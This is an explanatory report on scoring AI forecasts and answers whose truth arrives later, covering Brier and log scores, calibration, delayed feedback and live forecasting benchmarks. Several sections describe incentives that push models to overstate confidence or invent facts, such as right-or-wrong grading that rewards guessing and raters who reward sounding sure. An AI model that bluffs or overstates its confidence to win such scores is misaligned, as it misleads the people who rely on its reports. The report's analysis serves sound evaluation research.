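# Evaluating AI forecasts and answers when the truth arrives later

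## What it means to score a claim whose truth arrives later

Most tests of AI systems come with an answer key, so marking takes seconds. A forecast has no key because the event has not happened yet. Some answers about the present also lack one because checking them is slow. A doctor may name an infection two days before the laboratory has grown the culture, and a language model can now write a mathematical proof faster than mathematicians can check it. Evaluators still want to score such claims to compare systems and, increasingly, to train them. Most of their tools come from the older practice of grading human forecasters.

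### One forecast from start to finish

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question, dated July 1, 2026, on whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. The writer of such a question must fix the wording and name the source that will decide it, in this case the Office for National Statistics release of August 13. Unclear wording can cause problems years later. Many questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, stay open for a long time, and its *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates because "in the next 100 years" is unclear to a reader who doesn't know when the period began. An outside publication or the platform's administrators should decide the outcome.

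Then someone reports a probability. Suppose a model answers 0.8 on July 1. The question later closes, and nobody can add or revise a forecast after that. It should close before the answer becomes public, but often nobody knows in advance when that will happen. If the answer becomes public while the question is still open, Metaculus generally treats the question as resolved just before that moment, so that forecasters get no credit for forecasts made after the answer is public.

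On August 13 the statistics office publishes its figure. A person or a program compares it with the written rule and declares the outcome as 1 if the estimate exceeded 0.6% and 0 if it did not. This declaration is called the resolution. The figure is the ground truth, the fact against which the evaluator marks the claim. The evaluator can compute a score only after the resolution.

*ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024), a benchmark built on questions about the future, has separate fields in its data files for most of these stages: the date the forecast is due, the resolution date, the value to which the question resolved, and a true-or-false flag for whether it has resolved. While the flag is false, the outcome is censored, meaning that nobody has observed it yet. An evaluator who averages the scores available today therefore includes only the questions that resolved early, which may not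 resemble the rest.

### Horizon and lag

The forecast horizon is the time from a report to the event that settles it, and the feedback lag is the time from the report to the arrival of its score. For the growth question, both are 43 days because the question is about the published estimate, so publication is the settling event. If the question were about growth itself, the horizon would be zero, because the quarter ended on June 30, but the lag would still be 43 days.

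A diagnosis that awaits a laboratory result works the same way. The patient either has the infection or does not when the model answers, and the delay is the time the laboratory takes.

Machine-written proofs are a more extreme, current case. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

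Each of those proofs was valid or invalid on the day it appeared, so the horizon was zero, but the lags varied enormously. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Many of the others have no set date for a verdict. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own specialty, found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, and warned that acceptance would take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, which is a forecast about facts that already exist.

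Effort can shorten a lag of this kind. OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. People can also lengthen the lag. Later in October, the company announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them, so outsiders could not begin to check it, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes. A true horizon is different because no amount of work by the evaluator will produce next year's election result today.

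### The scores

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome y, or (p − y)². It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25, the usual baseline in reports such as *AIA Forecaster* (2025). The model that reported 0.8 on UK growth scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the estimate exceeds 0.6%, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

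The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, write it as y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) and use it as a training reward. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. The comparison of the two scores below uses natural logarithms.

| Reported probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log score, event happens | Log score, event fails |
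|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The Brier and log scores differ at extreme probabilities. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 on an event that then fails to happen worsens a forecaster's Brier score by less than 0.02 but their log score by 2.3, and a forecast of exactly 1 would make the log penalty infinite. Platforms avoid this by capping forecasts. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus limits yes-or-no predictions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The best possible result on its Baseline scale is +99.9 and the worst is −897, so one miss at maximum confidence cancels about nine hits at maximum confidence. These end points fit a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast earns zero.

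Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. This property applies to the expected score, and a single outcome provides very little evidence about whether 0.8 was a good number.

Suppose the evidence on July 1 supported a probability of 0.6. Anna reports 0.8 and Ben reports 0.6. If growth clears the bar, which happens six times in ten on these assumptions, Anna scores 0.04 and Ben 0.16, so Anna wins despite having overstated her case. Over many such questions Ben does better, averaging 0.24 to Anna's 0.28. But that gap of 0.04 is small compared with the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on one question, which is about 0.2. The expected gap reaches two standard errors only after nearly a hundred independent questions.

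A set of forecasting questions can contain fewer independent items than its size suggests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses 400 items from ForecastBench that contain only 355 distinct questions, because some questions recur with different dates. The benchmark's horizons range from 7 to 3,650 days. A hundred questions that resolve within weeks are manageable, but the results of a hundred ten-year questions would arrive in 2036, when hardly anyone will still be using the model being tested.

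Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them happen. Turtel and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the events happened. The average difference across bins is the expected calibration error. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, even though those answers don't show which events are more likely.

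The Brier score and the calibration error also don't always improve together. Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven answers from an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-32B, on each of 293 Metaculus questions. Compared with a single answer, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.239, while the calibration error worsened from 0.218 to 0.229. Differences that small may be noise, but they are still a reason to report both measures.

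### What makes a guess premature

A guess is premature if it is more definite than the evidence available at the time supports. A guess can be early or turn out wrong without being premature. If surveys and monthly figures justified a probability of 0.8 on July 1, then 0.8 was a sound report, even though the release was six weeks away. It was sound even if the event didn't happen, since one in five events given a well-founded probability of 0.8 should not happen. A report of 0.99 on thin evidence is premature even if the event happens.

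The fault takes two forms, which call for different remedies. A model may answer before it has enough evidence, even though it could have obtained more. For example, it may diagnose a bacterial infection from a sore throat without asking about fever or waiting for the culture. It should have asked, waited or declined to answer (which researchers call abstention). A model may also state more confidence than the evidence supports. Suppose it has all the evidence available to anyone on July 1, which supports a probability of 0.6, but it reports 0.8. If the forecast is due that day, the model can't wait for more evidence and should report a lower probability.

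The responses a model is allowed to give affect what a test can detect. If the model cannot wait or gather more information, the test can only catch overconfidence. If the model must name a diagnosis and cannot attach a probability, an evaluator may see that it committed too soon but cannot tell how sure it was.

Training a model to push every answer towards 0.5 would reduce premature guessing but make its forecasts worse. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, warns the model in its instructions that "both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you". When the evidence supports a probability of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, which is worse.

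### Waiting, replaying, substituting

An evaluator who lacks the truth has three options, and the simplest is to wait. In the dynamic benchmarks described in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), models answer unresolved questions and are scored once the questions resolve. Nobody knows the outcome when the model answers, so the model cannot have read it anywhere. The drawback is the wait until resolution, which averaged 42 days in the question set from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

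The evaluator can instead run a backtest, which asks for a forecast as of a past date about an outcome that is now known, so the answer can be scored at once. The UK growth question comes from such a test. The agent has to forecast the figure as of July 1, using only information published before that date, and the figure has since been published. A backtest is only as reliable as the barrier that keeps later information out. Leakage is any route by which that information reaches the model or shapes the questions.

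When the truth is far off and no settled cases are suitable, evaluators can use a provisional score instead and check it against the ground truth later. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) takes this approach to business strategies, whose results may be delayed, censored or private. It uses a fixed program to rank the strategies on evidence from the time of the decision. A pilot on 21 companies was too small to establish that the ranking beats chance.

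Even a machine-checked proof can differ from the proof being scored. According to the Hindustan Times article, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but if the team is right, the successful check does not verify the paper's argument and should not count towards its score.

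### Why "does delay discourage guessing?" is three questions

A model scored against later facts may learn to guess less, but the delay may not be the reason. Imagine two copies of one model. A human rater scores the first copy's answers immediately, by how convincing they seem. The second copy receives a Brier score six weeks later, based on what happened. If the second copy learns to guess less, the cause could be the delay or the switch from scoring how convincing answers seem to scoring how accurate they are.

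We can't tell from this comparison, because three things changed at once. The delay before scoring grew from nothing to six weeks. The judge also gained information, since the rater had only the answer to go on, whereas by August the growth figure is public and a fluent bluff no longer helps. The scoring rule changed from a mark for sounding right to a penalty that grows with misplaced confidence.

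In practice, later information and a lag in scoring can occur separately. Turtel and colleagues train on events whose outcomes they collected beforehand, so the reward involves no wait during training. But the system that determines the outcomes uses sources published after the forecast date, which the model never sees in training. They call this difference the "information gap". Their set-up therefore has later information with almost no lag. It is also easy to create a lag with no new information, by sealing a rater's mark in an envelope and opening it six weeks later.

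The scoring rule can matter more than either the delay or the judge's information. If a quiz gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing is better than leaving a blank, no matter when the score arrives or how much the judge knows by then. To attribute an effect to the delay itself, an experimenter has to hold the scoring rule and the judge's information fixed and change only the date on which the score arrives.

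## Theory: what a late score gives a forecaster reason to report

In theory, it is easy to change only when a score arrives. One calculates the forecaster's expected score for each possible report, changes the date, and checks whether a different report is now best. For the Brier score, the best report stays the same if the wait is the same length whichever way the event turns out.

### Why the date leaves the best report alone

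Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

No report can change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes. For Anna, who reported 0.8 when the evidence supported 0.6, this term is 0.04, which is the gap between her and Ben.

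Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how to construct all scores with this property. For a yes-or-no event, the construction starts with a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards everywhere, such as p² − p. A report of p selects the straight line that touches the curve at p. The forecaster receives the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. For this curve the two heights are −(1 − p)² and −p², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. A forecaster who believes the event has probability q expects a reward equal to the line's height at q. Each line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster maximizes the expected reward by reporting q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this kind of description to a 1956 result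 by McCarthy for events with finitely many outcomes.

Suppose the forecaster values a score that arrives in k months at δᵏ times its face value, where δ is a monthly discount factor such as 0.95. If the wait is k months whatever the outcome or the report, the expected score becomes δᵏ[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]. This is still lowest at p = q, so the length of the delay doesn't change the best report. The wait can also be random, as long as each possible length is just as likely after a Yes as after a No and the report doesn't affect it. The same argument applies to the log score and every other strictly proper score, because multiplying all the possible scores by the same positive number never changes which report is best.

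### When one outcome pays sooner

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. A Yes can resolve on the day the event happens, but a No usually has to wait for the deadline. A forecaster who discounts later scores then gives the two outcomes different weights, w1 for Yes and w0 for No. What follows is this report's own derivation. The expected discounted score is

w1·q(1 − p)² + w0·(1 − q)p²,

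and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best report:

p = q·w1 / (q·w1 + (1 − q)·w0).

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is 0.30, a Yes would resolve after 1 month and a No after 12, and the monthly discount factor is 0.95. Then w1 is 0.95, w0 is about 0.54, and the best report is 0.43. The forecaster overstates the chance of Yes because a bad score after a Yes arrives sooner and is discounted less. With a belief of 0.70 and the same dates, the best report is 0.80. If No resolves after 1 month and Yes after 12, the best report for a belief of 0.30 is 0.20. Discounting therefore pushes the report towards whichever outcome resolves sooner, which can look like overconfidence or caution, depending on the belief.

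A more general result, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) credit to Gneiting and Ranjan in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, confirms the formula. They explain that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. A forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying their probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

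They are concerned with the extreme case in which some outcomes get zero weight, as when the public judges economists only after a crash. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, they compared a well-informed forecaster, who knew the true average outcome each time, with an "extremist", who always added 2.5 to it. Over all the cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the well-informed forecaster. On only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. A live test that ends before the No answers have come in also gives those answers zero weight.

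Holding every score until the deadline fixes the problem with deadline questions. Both weights are then 0.54, and 0.30 is again the best report. A forecaster who was right about an early Yes waits eleven months longer for the score, and in this case a longer average lag produces more honest reports.

None of this matters for a forecaster that doesn't discount. Whether an AI model has any reason to discount depends on its training objective. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. Its objective simply adds up the scores from all the dates, so an early resolution earns no extra weight.

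### Answering now or waiting for better evidence

A forecaster may also be able to choose when to report. Suppose a question closes and resolves on day 40. The forecaster believes today that the event has probability 0.6, and expects an informative piece of news on day 30. The news will raise the belief to 0.9 with probability 0.625 and lower it to 0.1 otherwise. (These numbers are consistent, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6.)

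An honest report today has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An honest report after the news has an expected score of 0.09, whichever way the news goes. The improvement of 0.15 equals the variance of the belief the forecaster will hold on day 30, so waiting improves the expected score more when the news is likely to move the belief further.

If the evaluator accepts one submission, at a time the forecaster chooses, and ignores when it came in, the forecaster should wait because it will have more information later. The feedback lag doesn't affect this choice, since early and late submissions are both scored on day 40 and discounting shrinks their scores equally.

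An evaluator who wants a forecast before day 30 can score each day's current forecast and average the scores over the 40 days. A forecaster who says 0.6 at once and updates after the news expects an average score of (30 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.09)/40 = 0.2025. If silence counts as a forecast of 0.5, waiting 30 days to report gives a worse expected score of 0.21.

| What the forecaster does | One submission | Daily average, silence counted as 0.5 |
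|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.6 today and never updates | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Stays silent, then reports 0.9 or 0.1 after day 30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Reports 0.6 today and updates after day 30 | not possible | 0.2025 |

The reward for reporting early is small here because 0.6 is close to 0.5. A forecaster whose belief today is 0.5 would gain nothing by reporting it. But how the evaluator treats silence matters more than the averaging. If the evaluator averages only over days with a standing forecast, the silent forecaster gets 0.09 again, and waiting gives a much better score.

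Daily averaging gives the forecaster no reason to misreport. Each day's report affects only that day's score, and, as Gneiting and Raftery note, a sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper. The early 0.6 is as definite as the evidence on day 0, so it isn't premature. Another way to get early answers is to accept one submission and subtract a fixed penalty for each day of waiting. In the example, the forecaster gains 0.15 by waiting 30 days, so a penalty above 0.005 a day is enough to make them answer at once.

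Ye and colleagues use an objective close to the daily average. Their model forecasts each event on dates that the experimenters schedule, so it can't wait until the evidence is good. They prove that the model's expected shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the score lost by not finding evidence that was available on the date, and the reporting gap is the score lost by stating a probability that the evidence it has doesn't support.

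In the 40-day example, a model that fails to search on day 31 and repeats 0.6 has an information gap of 0.15. A model that finds good news and reports 0.99 instead of 0.9 has a reporting gap of 0.09², or about 0.008. The first gap is nearly twenty times the second, so a poor score on a dated forecast doesn't necessarily mean the model was overconfident. The proof assumes that nothing about the outcome leaks to the model beyond the dated evidence.

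Letting models choose when to submit also spoils comparisons between them. A model that submits on day 31 will beat an equally good model that submitted on day 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Weather forecasters often correct for easy and hard cases with a skill score, which places a forecaster's average score on a scale set by the averages of a reference forecast and a perfect one. Skill scores are generally improper even when they are built from a proper score. But for the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

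### Guessing, silence and the price of a wrong answer

Many tests of language models ask for an answer instead of a probability, and the model may say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model in advance what a mistake will cost. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number that the instructions state. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns on average

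c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is above t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where guessing scores better on average than leaving the answer blank, as in the quiz described earlier. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. On average, a blind guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point under right-or-wrong grading and loses almost a whole point at t = 0.5.

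Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the rest. The model that always guesses scores 70 points on average, and the one that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. With a threshold of t = 0.5, the guessing model averages 40 points and the other still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent facts after training that should have stopped it because the usual scoring rewards guessing. Developers tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and nine of the ten that the paper examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit. Kalai and colleagues propose adding explicit thresholds to these established benchmarks, because a separate test for invented facts would have little influence beside them.

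The arithmetic is right, but it's less clear how much of the guessing it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and adds other sources of overconfidence. Fine-tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities, training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they're correct, and models lack a way to separate what they don't know from what is truly random. If these causes are strong, new marking rules would remove only part of the overconfidence.

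Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that such errors survive later training because of how models are graded. They support this with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't report an experiment that changes the grading and then measures how often a model guesses, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

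They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like a wholly invented one, and a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. But they think three categories are still better than two. They also argue that web search alone won't solve the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

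The threshold rule is closely related to the Brier score. With a single threshold, the evaluator learns only which side of t the model's confidence is on, so an evaluator who sets t at 0.9 can't tell 0.91 from 0.99. The evaluator could instead ask for a confidence p and apply every threshold from 0 to 1, counting the model as having answered wherever p is above t. If the evaluator multiplies the marks at each threshold by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the average over all thresholds is half the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a term that the report can't affect. Gneiting and Raftery give the general version, due to Schervish, in which each proper score corresponds to its own weighting of the thresholds, with the Brier score weighting them all equally.

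None of these formulas depends on when the marks arrive. But the threshold t applies only if silence is final, and on a forecasting question it often isn't. In the 40-day example, with t = 0.5, a forecaster that answers Yes today expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it waits for the news, it can answer Yes or No with 90% confidence and expects 0.8. So it has good reason to wait, even though its confidence today is above the threshold. Right-or-wrong grading makes guessing better than never answering, but waiting is still better than guessing now, with an expected score of 0.9 instead of 0.6.

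### What delay costs a learner

This section has so far assumed that the forecaster knows its own beliefs and needs no practice. Late scores hurt a forecaster that is still learning, because it repeats each mistake until the first correction arrives. Researchers in online learning, who study predictions made round after round, measure this loss as regret. Regret is the total reward the best single strategy would have earned over all the rounds, minus the total reward the learner earned.

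Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay on a learner's regret depends on how the outcomes arise. In stochastic problems, where the outcomes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, delay adds a fixed amount to the regret. In adversarial problems, where the outcomes can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner, delay multiplies the regret.

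Their method for adversarial problems extends an idea that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. If feedback takes τ rounds to arrive, the method runs τ + 1 copies of the learning algorithm in rotation, so each copy receives the feedback on its last prediction before its next turn. But each copy learns from only one round in τ + 1. If the algorithm's regret after n rounds is at most f(n) without delay, the rotating copies together have a regret of at most (τ + 1)·f(n/(τ + 1)). When f(n) is √n, as is typical, this bound is √((τ + 1)n).

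In stochastic problems, every outcome comes from the same distribution, so feedback from an earlier round in which the learner made the same prediction is as informative as feedback from the current round. Joulani and colleagues keep a queue of feedback for each possible prediction, which the algorithm draws from. The extra regret then comes only from predictions whose feedback hasn't arrived yet.

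*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the orders of growth for one standard algorithm as √T + τ in the stochastic case and √(τT) in the adversarial case, where T is the number of rounds and τ is the lag. The table applies them to a lag of 42 rounds, which at one forecast a day matches the average wait in the question set that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues used. The table leaves out constant factors, so its entries are meaningful only relative to one another.

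| Forecasts made | Regret per forecast, no delay | Stochastic, lag of 42 | Adversarial, lag of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.205 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

In the stochastic case, delay adds almost nothing to regret per forecast after 100,000 forecasts. In the adversarial case, regret per forecast also falls towards zero, but it stays more than six times as high as without delay. The lag here is measured in rounds, not days. A learner that makes 100 forecasts a day and waits 42 days for each score has 4,200 scores outstanding at any time, and the bounds of Joulani and colleagues depend on that number.

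Later work estimates a smaller loss from delay. In bandit problems, a learner chooses among K options in each of T rounds and sees the reward only for the one it chose. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports that the best possible adversarial regret bound is of order √(TK) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With 10 options, 1,000 rounds and a lag of 42 rounds, this comes to about 305, compared with about 656 for the rotating copies.

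A forecaster has more information than a bandit learner, because once it knows the outcome, it can calculate the Brier score of every report it might have made. For learners with this much information, *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) cites a bound of order √(T + D)·ln N, where N is the number of options.

In all these results, delay affects how fast the learner approaches the best strategy but not what that strategy is. If the reward is a proper score, honest reporting is as good a strategy with late feedback as with immediate feedback. The bounds describe particular algorithms and are not measurements of language models. Joulani and colleagues also say that their proof that the slowdown is unavoidable covers only the case where the learner sees the reward of every option.

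### Where the argument breaks down

The bounds require delays to be independent of the learner's predictions or, in the stochastic case, at least of the outcomes. Deadline questions violate the second condition because Yes answers come in first, so a learner that trains on resolved questions will see too many Yes answers. When delays are random, the bounds also require a finite average delay. Some questions never resolve, and a learner that keeps receiving such questions accumulates outstanding scores without limit. The stochastic bound also requires independent outcomes from a stable distribution, which is doubtful for political or economic questions because many of them depend on the same few events.

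A forecast can also influence the event. If a bank's published forecast of a recession leads firms to cut investment, the probability q of a recession depends on the report p, so the proof that p = q is best no longer applies. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers have studied this problem as "influential forecasting".

Propriety also assumes that the forecaster wants only the best average score. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) show in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that the probabilities people report can depend on what they stand to gain or lose besides the payment for the forecast. The forecaster's attitude to risk can also affect the report. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes a 1970 analysis by Winkler and Murphy of the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. For the preferences they examined, forecasters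 who dislike risk report nearly equal probabilities, while those who seek it report very sharp ones.

A forecaster's attitude to risk can greatly change its best report. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score and the forecaster believes 0.8. If it values the square root of the reward, and so dislikes risk, its best report is about 0.74. If it values the square of the reward, and so likes risk, its best report is 1. A contest with a single prize for the top score can also encourage extreme reports, because a merely good score wins nothing.

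Training may also optimise something other than the average score. Ye and colleagues show that one common way of rescaling rewards during training can change which report a proper score rewards most. Or the score may not reflect the outcome, as when judges rate an answer before anyone knows what happened.

Judges of this kind can make delay harmful even if a proper score follows. Suppose a forecaster who believes the probability is q reports p. A rater immediately gives a bonus of 0.01 × p for sounding sure, and the Brier penalty arrives k months later, discounted by a factor of 0.95 a month. The best report is then q + 0.01/(2 × 0.95ᵏ), up to a maximum of 1. For a belief of 0.6, the best report is 0.605 if the penalty is immediate, 0.609 if it takes a year, 0.71 if it takes five years and 1 if it takes ten.

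## Live tests: asking now and scoring later

In a live test, models forecast events that haven't happened yet. Some scores arrive within a week, some are due in 2034, and some never come because the platform cancels the question. Organisers therefore need rules for freezing forecasts and for handling questions still open, and these rules affect which model appears to be winning.

### How the main tests work

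The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench almost entirely with software. According to *ForecastBench*, the software collects candidate questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have written questions and a crowd has given each a probability. The other five supply data, such as share prices or protest counts, which the software inserts into question templates. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise at least 10% above this month's value by a given date.

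The Institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks. The first sets had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two other questions. By October 2025 a set had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The program draws up the set ten days before the forecasts are due, but AI teams see it only 24 hours before, which leaves them too little time to answer by hand. Models must answer every question. Under the original rules, a missing forecast on a dataset question counts as 0.5, so a model can't raise its average by answering only the easy questions.

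Each dataset question asks for up to eight forecasts that differ only in their date, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. A market question asks for one forecast, which gets its final score only after the platform declares an outcome. In the original design, the program scored open market questions provisionally by the squared difference between the forecast and the crowd's latest probability. These provisional scores look better than final ones. A forecast of 0.3 scores a perfect 0 while the crowd also says 0.3, but it will average 0.21 after resolution even if 0.3 is exactly right. The Institute seems to have dropped this practice. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reproduces the human forecasters' published market score using only resolved questions.

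New entries appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that they need about that many days of data to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. A preliminary leaderboard shows entries once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission.

FutureX runs weekly, with submissions every Wednesday, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), which tests an agent called Milkyway on it. The questions have four levels of difficulty, which count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score, from easiest to hardest. The easiest questions offer a few options, the next level requires several answers and a wide search, and the top two levels are open-ended, with the most volatile quantities at the top. Models submit answers instead of probabilities, so the score doesn't show how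 sure a model was. The Milkyway results cover only questions that had resolved. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that live benchmarks of this kind involve a wait of days or weeks.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which has a leaderboard and a series of tournaments for forecasting bots. For the leaderboard, major models answer most of the platform's open questions from a fixed prompt and are scored as the questions resolve. Outside developers can enter bots in the tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists a main tournament every four months and a smaller one every two weeks. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, which resolved between January and May.

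Ten paid "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus picks for their forecasting records, answer some of the same questions as the bots. Under an early version of Metaculus's published protocol, bots and Pros forecast before the platform revealed its community prediction, so the bots couldn't copy it. Only the forecasts in place at that point counted, so nobody could improve a score by waiting for more news. People typically had one to three days to answer.

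The other competition is the Metaculus Cup, which lasts about four months and accepts both people and bots. Entrants can revise their forecasts, and those who stay closest to the truth for longest earn the most points, according to the Hindustan Times. Like the daily averaging in the earlier 40-day example, this scoring rewards forecasting early and then updating.

| Test | Horizons | When forecasts freeze | Questions still open |
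|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 7 days to 10 years for dataset questions; varies for market questions | On the due date of each two-week round | Market questions first scored against the crowd, now apparently left out |
| FutureX | Days or weeks | At the weekly submission | Left out of the Milkyway results |
| FutureEval main tournament | Up to about five months | When the community prediction appears, in the early protocol | No score until they resolve |
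| Metaculus Cup | Up to about four months | No early freeze; entrants can update | No score until they resolve |

### Where AI and human forecasters stand

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

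The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The Institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would not be unusual between two equally accurate forecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, since a test with too little data could miss a real difference. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

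The human forecasts in the comparison come from thirty-nine superforecasters who answered once, on July 21, 2024, and no one has asked them again. Cassi answered different questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute itself concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The Institute has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

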